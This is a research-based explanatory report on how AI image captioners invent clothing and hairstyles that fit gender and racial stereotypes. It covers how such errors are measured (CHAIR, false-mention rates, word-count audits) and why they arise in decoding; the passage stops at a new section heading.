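# Invented hairstyles and clothing in AI image captions: when stereotypes replace what the picture shows

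## What counts as an invented hairstyle or garment?

An image captioner is a model that writes descriptions of pictures. Captioners are used to label personal photographs, search picture collections and describe images for people who cannot see them. Their captions sometimes mention things that are not in the picture, an error that researchers call hallucination. Some hallucinations are about a person's appearance, such as a tie, dress or hairstyle that the photograph does not show, and these details often fit a stereotype about the person's gender or race.

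*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) prints one such caption, "a man in a suit and tie standing in a bathroom", beside its photograph, in which nobody wears a suit or a tie.

### How a captioner writes a sentence

Most captioners today are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. Most of these models combine a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making them more efficient. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common type of encoder, which cuts the picture into square patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Further layers adjust each vector using the others, so the numbers for a patch of shirt also reflect the face above it and the room behind. The projector then converts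 the vectors into the form in which the language model receives words.

The language model writes the caption one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, takes the likeliest (or draws one at random according to the probabilities), adds it to the sentence and starts again. The probability of a whole caption is therefore a product:

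p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the picture's vectors and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens. The 2018 captioner that wrote the bathroom caption had an older design, but it also wrote one word at a time. For the fifth word, its only inputs were the photograph and the words "a man in a".

Those four words carry a good deal of information by themselves. In the human captions that served as training data, Bhargava counted 2,658 occurrences of "a man in a", and in 433 of them, about one in six, the next word was "suit". A model could learn that much without ever receiving a picture. This is the language prior: how likely a word is given the words before it, whatever the picture shows. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Decoding*, use Bayes' rule to separate the prior from the picture's contribution. Rearranged, their equation is

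P(word | picture, text) = P(word | text) × [P(picture | word, text) / P(picture | text)]

The factor before the bracket is the language prior. The bracket is above 1 when the picture supports the word and below 1 when the picture is evidence against it. In a made-up example, the photograph shows a man in a bathrobe. After "a man in a", the prior gives "suit" a probability of 0.16 and "bathrobe" 0.01. If the picture halves the probability of "suit" and multiplies that of "bathrobe" by five, the results are 0.08 and 0.05. "Suit" is still more likely, even though the picture changed both probabilities in the right direction.

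### Three conditions

In this report, an attribute is any describable feature of a person's appearance, such as a hairstyle, garment or accessory. An invention is stereotype-driven when a caption asserts an attribute that is absent from the picture, and this error happens more often for one perceived group than for another. We say "perceived" because a photograph does not record anyone's identity. Researchers use the gender or race that an observer assigns from appearance, which may differ from the person's own.

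A caption should count as inventing a hairstyle or garment only if it asserts that the item is present. "A man without a tie" contains the word "tie" but doesn't invent one. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, raise the same objection to measures that match single words, which treat "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" alike.

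A little notation helps with the other two conditions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, modelled how people choose words for a picture. They estimated the chance that someone uses a word when the thing it names is there, and they assumed that nobody uses the word when the thing is missing. For human writers the assumption fitted the data reasonably well. Captioners break it. So write m for the chance that a caption names an attribute that is present, f for the chance that it names one that is absent, and q for the share of a group's pictures in which the attribute is present. The share of that group's captions that name the attribute is

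mq + f(1 − q)

The false-mention rate, f, is the share of pictures without an attribute whose captions name it anyway. Stereotype-driven invention is a difference in f between groups. A word count adds correct and false mentions together, so very different captioners can produce the same count. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures of Black men and 5 of 100 pictures of white men show dreadlocks, and a captioner names them in 60 percent of the pictures that show them and in no others. The word appears 18 times for Black men and 3 times for white men, a sixfold gap with no inventions. Now suppose only 10 of the pictures of Black men show dreadlocks, and the captioner names them correctly in 6 of those and wrongly in 12 of the other 90. The counts are still 18 and 3, but two thirds of the mentions for Black men are false.

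Much of the published evidence on Black hairstyles consists of word counts, while the evidence on invented menswear includes captions that researchers checked against the pictures.

A single caption cannot meet the definition, because f is a rate. The bathroom caption is certainly an invention, but whether it belongs to a stereotyped pattern depends on how often the same captioner wrongly describes women as wearing suits. Even a clear difference in f would not establish the cause, since photographs of men might, for example, be taken in offices more often.

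### Three neighbouring errors

Selective mention is a difference in m. The attribute is present, and the caption names it more readily for one group than for another. Bhargava observed that the captioner that described men as wearing suits when they weren't also failed to mention suits that women were wearing. People do something similar with gender words. When at least four of five human writers used a gendered word for a photograph showing one person, Bhargava's counts imply that the remaining writer chose a neutral word such as "person" for 39 percent of the pictures of men and 31 percent of those of women. All of these captions can be true, since the skew is in what the writers thought worth mentioning.

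Mislabelling means giving a real feature the wrong name, such as calling a denim jacket a suit. Something in the picture prompted the word, so it makes sense to count mislabelling separately from invention.

Getting the person's gender wrong is a separate error, which can occur with or without invented clothes. In one of Bhargava's examples, the captioner described a woman on a bike as "a man riding a bike with a dog on the back", with no mention of clothing. Another caption might correctly identify a woman but describe a dress she is not wearing. A measure that checks only the gender word would pass that caption, and Hirota and colleagues criticise such measures for ignoring the rest of the sentence. The two errors can still be connected, because captions tend to mention the person first, and a mistaken "man" can then influence how the captioner describes the clothes.

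### Hard cases

The definitions are hardest to apply to hair. An afro is tightly curled hair grown out into a rounded shape, so a caption that uses the word for closely cropped curls mislabels real hair, while one that uses it for a shaved head invents hair. Two careful observers would disagree about some cases in between, and it is better to report that disagreement than to force a verdict.

Twists and dreadlocks are easier to tell apart, at least close up. A twist is two strands of hair wound round each other, which the wearer can undo, while a dreadlock is hair that has locked together into a single rope. They can look the same in a street photograph, where a head may be a few dozen pixels wide, so calling twists "dreadlocks" counts as mislabelling rather than invention.

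These cases are better counted separately from inventions, even though the caption is wrong either way and the person described may mind just as much. Counting them together would distort comparisons between groups. Twists and tight curls are more common among Black people, so a captioner whose only fault was confusing similar hairstyles would make more "dreadlocks" and "afro" errors on pictures of Black people. The false-mention rate would then differ by race even if the captioner never mentioned dreadlocks when the picture showed nothing like them. Both kinds of error are worth knowing about, but they need different fixes.

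A caption may also mention something that the picture neither shows nor rules out. An open collar with a bare throat shows that there is no tie, but a scarf wound over the collar leaves it unclear whether there is one. Similarly, a photograph that cuts a person off at the shoulders contains no evidence about hair, so a caption that mentions an afro is unsupported but not demonstrably false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes this distinction for objects in general. An "intrinsic" hallucination names something wrong or definitely missing, and an "extrinsic" one names something that the picture cannot confirm. A scoring method called OpenCHAIR applies the distinction. As *AdaIAT* (2026) describes it, a language model classifies each object in a caption as real, hallucinated or uncertain, and the uncertain ones are left out of the calculation.

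Dropping them keeps the false-mention rate accurate, but they are worth counting separately. A captioner that writes "dreadlocks" for a torso whose head is out of frame has only the body, the clothes and the surroundings to go on, so the word is fairly direct evidence of its assumptions.

### COCO and the CHAIR measure

Much of the research on hallucinated objects uses one collection of pictures, Microsoft's COCO (Common Objects in Context). For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) gathered 328,000 images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They wanted everyday scenes with several things going on, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which return fewer portraits of a single object. Paid workers then marked the objects. The project chose 91 categories and released outlines for 80 of them in 2014. Chen, Fang and colleagues added five captions per picture, each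 written by a different person. They instructed the writers to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. A tie may therefore be in the photograph even if none of the five captions mentions it.

The standard measure of invented objects grew out of this collection. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, called it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions:

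CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A program reduces the caption's words to the singular and looks them up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person". An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Both sources are needed because, with the outlines alone, some correct words would count as hallucinations, a problem similar to the one with twists and dreadlocks. For instance, COCO outlines only dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables.

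The table below covers four captions. The bench example comes from Rohrbach and colleagues, and the suit and tie example comes from Bhargava. The other two are made up for comparison, and the person in them wears no suit and has a shaved head.

| Caption | Actually invented | Objects CHAIR counts | Hallucinated, by CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
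| A man in a suit and tie standing in a bathroom | suit, tie | person, tie | tie |
| A man in a suit standing in a bathroom | suit | person | none |
| A man with dreadlocks standing in a bathroom | dreadlocks | person | none |

CHAIR counts seven objects, two of them hallucinated, so the score per object is 2/7, or 0.29. It counts two of the four captions as containing a hallucination, so the score per caption is 0.50. But all four captions contain an invention, and there are five inventions in total. CHAIR does not count the suit and the dreadlocks because COCO has no category for them.

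The synonym list that Rohrbach and colleagues published with their code for CHAIR covers little of a person's appearance. It has no entries for suits, dresses or hairstyles, and the only entry containing "hair" is the hair drier. The line for ties is "tie, bow, bow tie", which omits "necktie" and counts a bow in a girl's hair as a tie. "Man" and "woman" are both listed under "person", so CHAIR doesn't penalize a caption for getting someone's gender wrong. Some of these gaps go back to the choice of categories for COCO. Lin and colleagues considered "hair" and "jacket" among the 272 candidates but left both off the final list. That list included hats, shoes and eyeglasses, but the 2014 release omitted them.

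CHAIR was meant to measure objects, so none of this was an oversight. It becomes a problem when people take a good CHAIR score as proof that captions are faithful in general, and the measure is still widely used. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) scores its method with the original vocabulary on 500 COCO pictures. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports that its correction lowers the per-object rate to 10.0 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2 percent on InstructBLIP, two openly available vision-language models. Those figures don't cover invented suits or afros, which could have become rarer, become more common or stayed the same.

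Newer measures cover a wider vocabulary. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption, then compares them with those in human captions and object detections. On a set of COCO captions that people had checked for hallucinations, it found 13.6 percent more hallucinated objects than CHAIR did. It should catch an invented suit, but it is less certain to catch an invented hairstyle, because it looks for objects and an afro is more naturally a property of a person. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) used CHAIR alongside measures of gender bias and left hallucination metrics that go "beyond objects" for later work.

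Even for ties, which CHAIR does count, the score measures something different from the false-mention rate. Its per-object version divides by all the objects the captions mention, whereas the false-mention rate divides by the number of pictures in which nobody wears a tie, separately for each group. A captioner that correctly lists more chairs and tables will therefore improve its per-object score even if it invents just as many ties.

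## Which absent clothes and hairstyles have captioners described?

The best-supported cases are captions that a researcher compared with the picture, and they concern clothes. The bathroom caption is one of three that Bhargava prints from the same captioner. The other two are "a man in a suit and tie looking at a laptop" and "a man in a suit and tie looking at a cell phone". Nobody in the three photographs wears a suit or a tie, but all three captions mention both.

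Bhargava chose these captions as illustrations and does not report how many men without suits the captioner described, or how many of those captions mentioned a suit. The examples show that the captioner sometimes invented suits for men, but it could have done so one time in ten or one in a thousand. The rate for women is unknown, because Bhargava's remark about them concerns suits they were wearing that the captions left out, and it gives no count.

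The other checked case is a pink dress. In their 2024 paper, Hirota and colleagues write that captioners trained on COCO had described a pink dress on women who were not wearing one, a finding they credit to the 2022 study by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia. The remark is half a sentence long and doesn't include a count or describe the photographs, so it could cover two kinds of error. The captioner invented a dress if the woman was wearing jeans and a T-shirt, but got only the colour wrong if she was wearing a blue dress. The second error would be mislabelling, though pink would still fit the stereotype.

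Both examples involve older captioners trained on COCO's short captions. The suit captions come from a 2018 model, and the pink dress comes from a study published in 2022. Later research on appearance words covers newer models and far more text, but it mostly compares descriptions of one group with descriptions of another.

### Comparing words between groups

In this kind of audit, researchers give a vision-language model pictures of people from different perceived groups and list the words it uses more often for one group than for another. Hairstyles feature prominently in three such audits.

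Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to build PAIRS, a set of 200 pictures. They started with a picture of a scene, such as a person cooking dinner, and asked for variations until they had a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same scene. They compared the wording of texts about ten of the 50 scenes. A suspicious viewer might connect each of these ten with crime, as with a person beside a window who could be a homeowner or a burglar. Four openly available models (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) each wrote 18 texts for every one of these 40 pictures, three for each of six prompts.

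To find the words that set a group apart, Fraser and Kiritchenko computed a score for each word w and group D:

s(w) = log₂ [(uses of w for D / all words for D) / (uses of w for the others / all words for the others)]

A word scores 0 if it makes up the same share of the text for the group as for everyone else, and 1 if its share is twice as large. The researchers kept words that appeared at least three times and scored above 0.6, which corresponds to a share about one and a half times as large as for everyone else.

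Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, applied the same score to far more text. They used 171,000 pictures made with another image generator, Stable Diffusion. Within each set of pictures, the occupation and setting stay the same while two attributes of the person vary, chosen from race, gender and physical type (such as old or tattooed). They ran five open models on all the pictures and OpenAI's GPT-4o on a smaller sample.

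The scores produced long lists of words, so the researchers had GPT-4 pick out those that might refer to stereotypes, without seeing the pictures. To test this filter, three people judged 300 of the words. They agreed with 82 percent of GPT-4's picks, but GPT-4 had picked only 29 percent of the words that they considered stereotypical or offensive. A word missing from the final lists may therefore still be stereotypical or offensive.

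In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used photographs of real people instead. They collected ten from Google Images for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations, from nurse to basketball player. Five vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 16 descriptions of each photograph, as did Midjourney, which can also describe pictures. The researchers then used a method called Marked Words to find words whose frequency in descriptions of one group differed significantly from their frequency in descriptions of an "unmarked" group, here white people or men.

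| Audit | Pictures compared | Texts per model | Words that make the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and Kiritchenko | 40 generated pictures, in matched sets of four | 720 | At least 3 uses and about 1.5 times the share |
| Howard and colleagues | About 171,000 generated pictures, in matched sets of 10 to 30 | About 2.6 million (fewer for GPT-4o) | At least 10 uses (3 for GPT-4o), twice the share, and picked by GPT-4 |
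| Huang and colleagues | 700 photographs, not matched | 11,200 | Significantly more frequent than for the comparison group |

The prompts matter too. Huang and colleagues asked for descriptions, but in PAIRS only one prompt in six simply asked the model to describe the picture. The others asked for a story, a character's backstory, a self-description in the person's own voice (in two versions) or five keywords about "people like the person in this image". Howard and colleagues took three of their five main prompts from that set, and their other two also asked for keywords.

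A model that writes a backstory has to invent details. LLaVA's word list for Black people in PAIRS includes the names Amara, Kwame and Zavier, and its list for white people includes Jack, Olivia and Ethan. The pictures don't show names, but making one up for a backstory isn't a captioning error. Some of the hair words on the lists may also have been invented for the backstories.

### Afros, dreadlocks and braids

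The same few hairstyles appear in all three audits. In PAIRS, three of the four models used "dreadlock" and "afro" disproportionately for Black people. The fourth, mPLUG-Owl, had only one comparable word, "curly". LLaVA's list also contains "afro_hairstyle" and "braid", and "dreadlock" is its fourth most frequent entry.

Howard and colleagues found "dreadlocks" among the characteristic words for Black men in all five open models. The words for Black women vary more. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 produced "afro", "braids", "cornrows" and "dreadlocks", while BakLLaVA, a related model, produced "puffy" and "frizzy". GPT-4o's list for Black women begins with "braids" and "afro", but the words printed for Black men include no hairstyle. In *VisBias*, "braids" is characteristic of how GPT-4V (an earlier OpenAI model), GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 describe Black people.

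Any of these words might be correct. Fraser and Kiritchenko inspected their pictures to check that the four versions of a scene matched in everything except race and gender. Hair is part of what makes a generated person look Black or white, so a set could pass this inspection with dreadlocks in one picture and straight hair in the next. They also acknowledge that the pictures rely on physical features "stereotypically associated" with each group. When asked for a Black man, Midjourney may well have drawn the dreadlocks that LLaVA then described.

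The hallucinations that Fraser and Kiritchenko identify are all weapons, not hairstyles or garments. For the scene with a baseball bat, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a handgun in its texts about the Black man and a knife in those about the white woman. It also added a gun to a picture of a Black person in a ski mask. Two of these three additions fit a stereotype about Black people and crime.

In the scene by the window, it is hard to tell from the words alone whether the captioners invented a hairstyle. Only one picture in this scene shows a Black man, and "dreadlock" is characteristic of both LLaVA's and miniGPT-4's texts about him. Their agreement makes it more likely that he has dreadlocks, but both models were built on the same language model, Vicuna, so they could also share a learned association between Black men and dreadlocks. For the Black woman in the same scene, miniGPT-4's words include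 "afro_hairstyle" while LLaVA's include "curly". Both could describe her hair accurately, or miniGPT-4 could have mislabelled looser curls as an afro. PAIRS is available to download, and looking at 20 pictures of Black people would settle these questions.

That would be a much larger job for the 171,000 pictures in the audit by Howard and colleagues. Besides testing GPT-4's filter, they had people check a sample of automatic toxicity scores, but those people read the generated text without the pictures, so they couldn't catch an invented hairstyle either. The researchers caution that the pictures may also be biased in how they depict different groups. If Stable Diffusion drew dreadlocks on an unrealistically large share of Black men, accurate descriptions would repeat the stereotype without inventing anything.

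There are also some signs that the models responded to the pictures. GPT-4V's list for Black people in *VisBias* contains both "bald" and "braids", and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's list for Black men contains "bald", "fade" and "dreadlocks". A model that gave every Black man the same stereotyped hair would not produce this mixture. The lists fit pictures of people with varied hair, but this is weak evidence because a model could also invent several hairstyles.

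### Headscarves, suits and leather jackets

Among the garments, "hijab" has the most consistent pattern. In *VisBias*, it is characteristic of women and of Middle Eastern people in the descriptions from all six systems. Accurate captions could produce this pattern, even though only 70 of the 700 photographs are of Middle Eastern women. Suppose that 35 of these women wear a hijab and nobody else in the collection does. A captioner that made no mistakes would then mention a hijab for 10 percent of the women and none of the men, and for a quarter of the Middle Eastern people and none of the white people, which would make the word characteristic of both groups.

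Howard and colleagues also list "hijab", "sombrero" and "kimono" among the cultural items that their models mentioned disproportionately for some group. Their pictures show people at work, such as plumbers or accountants. If a model mentions a sombrero when describing an accountant, it may have invented the hat, or Stable Diffusion may have drawn one in the picture.

The *VisBias* lists are also consistent with Bhargava's observations about suits. All six systems used "tie" disproportionately for men, and five did so with "suit". Four favoured "blazer" for women, and four favoured "blouse". The men in the photographs may have worn more suits, but the models may also have used different words for similar clothes. A blazer and a suit jacket can look much the same, especially in a photograph cropped at the waist. In that case, a woman in a trouser suit would be described as wearing a "blazer"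 and her male colleague a "suit", and neither caption would contain an invented garment.

Other entries in *VisBias* show that the lists depend heavily on which photographs the search happened to return. "Pasta" is on four of the six systems' lists for white people. GPT-4o's list for white people also includes "wig" and "barrister", and Gemini's includes "wig". Barristers are courtroom lawyers who wear wigs in some countries, and lawyers are one of the seven occupations. Each photograph received 16 descriptions, so a single photograph of a barrister could account for 16 mentions of a wig. Gemini's lists also include the surnames of two basketball players, Embiid for Black people and Nowitzki for white people. Chance differences between photographs could also have put braids and blazers on the lists.

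Clothing words from PAIRS are more informative, because the pictures in each set were meant to match. "Leather_jacket" is characteristic of Black people for three of the four models. If the people in each set wore the same clothes, the models either invented leather jackets for Black people, described their other jackets as leather, or mentioned real leather jackets more readily when the wearer was Black. The clothes may also have differed. Fraser and Kiritchenko accepted small differences that they judged irrelevant to how a person would interpret the scene, and these might have included a change from denim to leather.

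The design of PAIRS rules out most of these explanations for one garment. In one scene, all four people wear an orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence, but "jumpsuit" is on InstructBLIP's list for Black people, meaning the word made up at least one and a half times as large a share of its text about them. Since the jumpsuit is in all four pictures, this looks like selective mention. In the same scene, all four models connected the Black man with crime or prison, and none connected the white woman with either.

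### What a gap in word counts leaves open

The previous section's formula for a group's mention rate, mq + f(1 − q), can be turned round to find how much invention a given rate allows. Call the mention rate r, and recall that q is the share of pictures showing the attribute and m the chance that a caption names it when it is there. Since m must lie between 0 and 1, the false-mention rate f must lie between two limits:

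(r − q) / (1 − q) ≤ f ≤ r / (1 − q)

A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. Suppose that 40 percent of a group's pictures show an afro. If 55 percent of the captions mention one, at least 15 of every 100 captions must be wrong, which is a quarter of the 60 for pictures without an afro. That would prove invention without anyone matching captions to pictures. But if 40 percent of the captions mention an afro, as a faultless captioner's would, f could be anything from 0 to two thirds. It would be two thirds if the captioner missed every real afro and invented all the ones it mentioned, which is absurd but can't be ruled out from the total alone.

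Using these limits requires both r and q, and the lists in the three audits give neither. They show only that a word was more frequent for one group, which could happen for any combination of reasons. The captioner in the previous section that invented no dreadlocks still mentioned them six times as often for Black men as for white men. If the texts are equally long, that gap gives "dreadlocks" a score of log₂ 6, or about 2.6, far above the cut-off of 1 that Howard and colleagues used.

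A high score doesn't mean that a word was common either. The researchers' collection has 7,936 pictures for each combination of race and gender, and each open model responded to five prompts about each picture, three times per prompt. That makes 119,040 responses about Black men per model, but a word needed only ten uses to qualify. "Dreadlocks" could therefore have appeared in fewer than one response in 10,000, or in a large share of them. Because the researchers ranked words by score, a rare word almost exclusive to one group could appear above a common one.

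The score also divides by the number of words, whereas a mention rate divides by the number of pictures. This usually makes little difference because most prompts produced texts of similar length for all groups, but Howard and colleagues found that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model wrote backstories about three times as long for white women as for Indian women. If it mentioned a dress once in every backstory, the mention rate would be the same for both groups, but "dress" would make up about three times as large a share of the text about Indian women.

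Captioners could also create a gap by mentioning a hairstyle selectively, even if it were equally common in both groups. There is good reason to suspect this, because the models mention race selectively. In PAIRS, words such as "Black" and "African-American" appeared frequently in texts about Black people, while the models did not call white people white or Caucasian. Huang and colleagues noticed much the same in descriptions of photographs. *When AI Describes Race* compared how often captioners mention race across three collections of pictures, including one from Brazil, and also found that they often treated white as the default. If a model regularly leaves out what it treats as ordinary, it may mention a Black woman's braids but not a white woman's.

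Occupations in *VisBias* provide a clearer example, because the researchers collected equal numbers of photographs of female and male doctors. *VisBias* reports that the models still used "doctor" predominantly for men and "nurse" predominantly for women. Unlike the difference in suits, this one cannot come from unequal numbers in the collection. Some of the women may have looked less recognisably like doctors, for instance if fewer had a stethoscope. If not, the models named the same occupation differently depending on gender. A comparable test for hair would need pictures with equal numbers of people wearing each hairstyle, or at least a record of who wears what.

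### Newer captioners and longer descriptions

Captioners have improved a great deal since 2018. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Four were older captioners and five were general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models described 100 pictures from COCO and 100 film stills chosen for their complicated social situations, such as a boy yelping as a chuckling nurse vaccinates him. For each picture, 20 people wrote descriptions and another group voted for the best one, which served as the standard.

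The general-purpose models came close to the best human descriptions and almost eliminated hallucinations on both sets of pictures. Murlidaran and Eckstein counted a hallucination when a description named something absent from the picture, unless it was a wrong name for something present. This separated invention from mislabelling, which the comparisons of words could not do. For the newer models, they picked out descriptions that differed from the human ones, then asked the model follow-up questions to find out what had gone wrong.

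This is good evidence that current models rarely invent the main objects in a scene. It is weaker evidence about ties and hairstyles, because the researchers told the newer models to write a single sentence and leave out objects that didn't help explain what was happening, and a man's tie seldom does. The models still mentioned some clothes, such as a surfer's "brightly colored shorts" in one of the printed examples, but a model that rarely describes appearance has few chances to get it wrong. The older captioners received no such instruction, so the instruction may account for part of the improvement.

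The number of pictures also limits what the test could detect. A model that made no errors in 200 descriptions could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a service that captions a million photographs would make about 15,000 errors. A false-mention rate for ties would be even less certain, because only the pictures that show someone without a tie would count towards it.

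Longer descriptions give a model more opportunities to invent something. In 2024, Hirota and colleagues measured this in three methods that use language models to enrich short captions. The most elaborate, ShareGPT4V, relied on an OpenAI model with vision and produced captions averaging 166 tokens, against 11 for COCO's human captions. By the CHAIR measure, 20.7 percent of ShareGPT4V's captions contained at least one hallucinated object. The other two methods, FuseCap and CapsFusion, averaged 40 and 17 tokens and had rates of 9.2 and 3.5 percent. The human captions scored zero because CHAIR treats anything they mention as present.

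The researchers then trained copies of the captioner BLIP on each set of captions and tested the copies on new pictures. This comparison is fairer to the human captions because a trained captioner could make mistakes of its own.

| Captions used for training | Average length of new captions, in tokens | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that were hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
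| COCO (human) | 10.9 | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 15.3 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| FuseCap | 42.0 | 13.2% | 6.3% |
| ShareGPT4V | 153.8 | 21.5% | 6.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the share of captions with an error rose more than fourfold, while the share of mentioned objects that were wrong roughly doubled. The captioner became less accurate about each object, but much of the rise in captions with errors came from it mentioning more objects.

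Longer captions also mention clothing more often. Hirota and colleagues print a photograph of a girl at a table. The human caption mentions only the girl, the table, some sandwiches and milk, but the ShareGPT4V caption adds that she wears "a vibrant green shirt". COCO has no category for shirts, so the rates in the table don't include any mistakes about them.

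## How does a word enter a caption without support in the picture?

A captioner chooses one word at a time, so an invented garment can enter a caption with a low probability, as long as no other single word is likelier. In the COCO training captions, "suit" followed "a man in a" only 16 percent of the time. But many of the other words begin descriptions of ordinary clothes, such as "a black shirt" or "a blue jacket", so the probability of ordinary clothes is split among several colour words.

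### How a minority word wins

The table below shows the chance of each next word after "a man in a" for a photograph of a man in a blue T-shirt. All the numbers are invented except the 16 percent. No single word in the last row has a chance above 5 percent.

| Next word | From the preceding words alone | With a blurred view of the man | With a clear view of the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| suit | 16% | 15% | 2% |
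| black | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| blue | 12% | 14% | 74% |
| red | 9% | 8% | 1% |
| all other words together | 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the blurred photograph, the three colours together have a probability of 35 percent, more than twice that of "suit", but "suit" is still the most likely single word. A captioner that always picks the most likely word therefore writes "suit", and one that samples words according to their probabilities writes it 15 percent of the time. When the view is clear, the picture easily outweighs the captioner's habit, so an unsupported word is most likely to appear where the visual evidence is weak, for instance because the collar occupies only a few pixels.

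Some captioners keep several unfinished sentences and choose the one with the highest overall probability, a method called beam search. This method can still choose a garment that isn't in the picture. If, after "a man in a", the word "blue" has a probability of 0.14 and "shirt" follows it 60 percent of the time, "blue shirt" gets 0.14 × 0.6, or about 0.08, while "suit" gets 0.15. The accurate description needs two words to name the garment, and each one lowers its probability.

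Bhargava found that a captioner used a common kind of phrase far more often than its training captions did. Of the 6,282 training captions that mentioned one male and one female person, 3,153 (50 percent) joined them in a phrase such as "a man and a woman", with the male word first. The captioner mentioned both in 95 of its captions for new pictures, and 89 of these (94 percent) used that kind of phrase. Favouring likely words would have this effect, although the captioner may also have been poor at telling what each person was doing.

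### Label bias and the gender word

Bhargava attributes the invented suits to label bias, a problem that computer scientists first described in models that label the items of a sequence one by one. At every step, the probabilities of the possible next words must add up to 1, even if all the words fit the picture badly, so a poor fit makes a word less likely only if some other word fits better.

This matters most where the text leaves few alternatives. The chance of continuing "a man in a" with "suit and tie" is

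p(suit | a man in a, v) × p(and | a man in a suit, v) × p(tie | a man in a suit and, v)

where v again stands for the picture. Suppose that, going by the words alone, "tie" has a 95 percent chance at the last step and all other words share 5 percent. The photograph shows a bare throat, which makes "tie" ten times less likely relative to the others. That leaves 0.095 for "tie" against 0.05 for everything else, and after rescaling so that the total is 1, "tie" still has a 66 percent chance. These numbers are invented too, but they would explain why all three of Bhargava's suit captions also mention a tie.

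The rule that probabilities add up to 1 can't fully explain these errors. A product of next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over captions, and the captioner has the entire picture from the first word onwards. If it had learned perfectly, it would give "suit" almost no chance for a man in a T-shirt, so it would almost never reach "suit and". The second error, adding a tie, more likely comes from the training data. Human captions are mostly true, so when "a man in a suit and" appeared in training, the picture nearly always showed a man in a suit, probably with a tie. Learning to check the picture for a tie would have improved the model's predictions very little. Once the model has wrongly written "suit", it is in a situation that its training hardly covered. Label bias therefore helps to explain how one invented word leads to another, but the first invention also requires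 the captioner to make poor use of the picture.

The gender word can start such a chain, since captions usually name the person before the clothes. In another invented example, a captioner gives "man" a 55 percent chance and "woman" 45 percent for a person seen from behind. "Suit" has a 16 percent chance after "a man in a" and 1 percent after "a woman in a". Before the captioner writes either gender word, the chance of "suit" is 0.55 × 0.16 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 9 percent. After it writes "man", the chance is 16 percent, and the sentence doesn't show that "man" was only slightly more likely than "woman". If the picture had made "woman" slightly more likely instead, the chance would have been 1 percent.

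This can happen even when the captioner gets everyone's gender right. It may correctly write "man" and "woman" for two people in identical T-shirts, both seen equally poorly, and still invent a suit only for the man. The false-mention rates would then differ by gender even though the visual evidence about clothes was the same. The size of the effect in COCO is unclear because Bhargava doesn't give a matching count for "a woman in a".

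### Captioners that fill in words in any order

Some captioners use diffusion, which starts with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested six of them. At each step, the model predicts words for all the blanks and keeps some of the predictions, usually the most probable ones. Because it can use words on both sides of a blank, it may fill in "suit" before "man" and then be more likely to choose "man", so clothes can influence the predicted gender as well as the reverse.

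Writing from left to right does not appear to be the main cause of invented objects, since these models don't write that way and still don't produce far fewer. In captions for 500 COCO pictures, 11.7 to 19.8 percent of the objects they mentioned were hallucinated, by the CHAIR measure. The range for four left-to-right models was 12.6 to 26.6 percent.

Atabuzzaman and Thomas ran a better-controlled comparison, testing the same models both ways. They made two of the diffusion models, Dimple and LaViDa-LLaDA, write one word at a time from left to right, without retraining them. The share of hallucinated objects, measured by CHAIR, fell from 19.6 to 16.2 percent for Dimple and from 18.4 to 17.5 percent for LaViDa-LLaDA. These modest drops are good evidence that most invented objects have a cause other than writing order. But CHAIR covers many kinds of objects, including clocks and dining tables,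 so the word "man" could have a large effect on "suit" and still barely change the total.

Invented objects also tended to appear later than real ones, by an average of 22 to 26 out of 128 steps in two of the models. In one description of a living room, the model added a vase at step 126 and a clock at step 127, though neither was in the picture. By then most of the sentence was in place, and a phrase such as "a ___ on the wall" leaves few plausible words. This fits the idea that the surrounding text leads the model to invent objects. However, these models fill in their most confident choices first, so a word that the picture supports only weakly will tend to appear near the end whether or not the surrounding text prompted it.

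### LIC: how much a caption gives away

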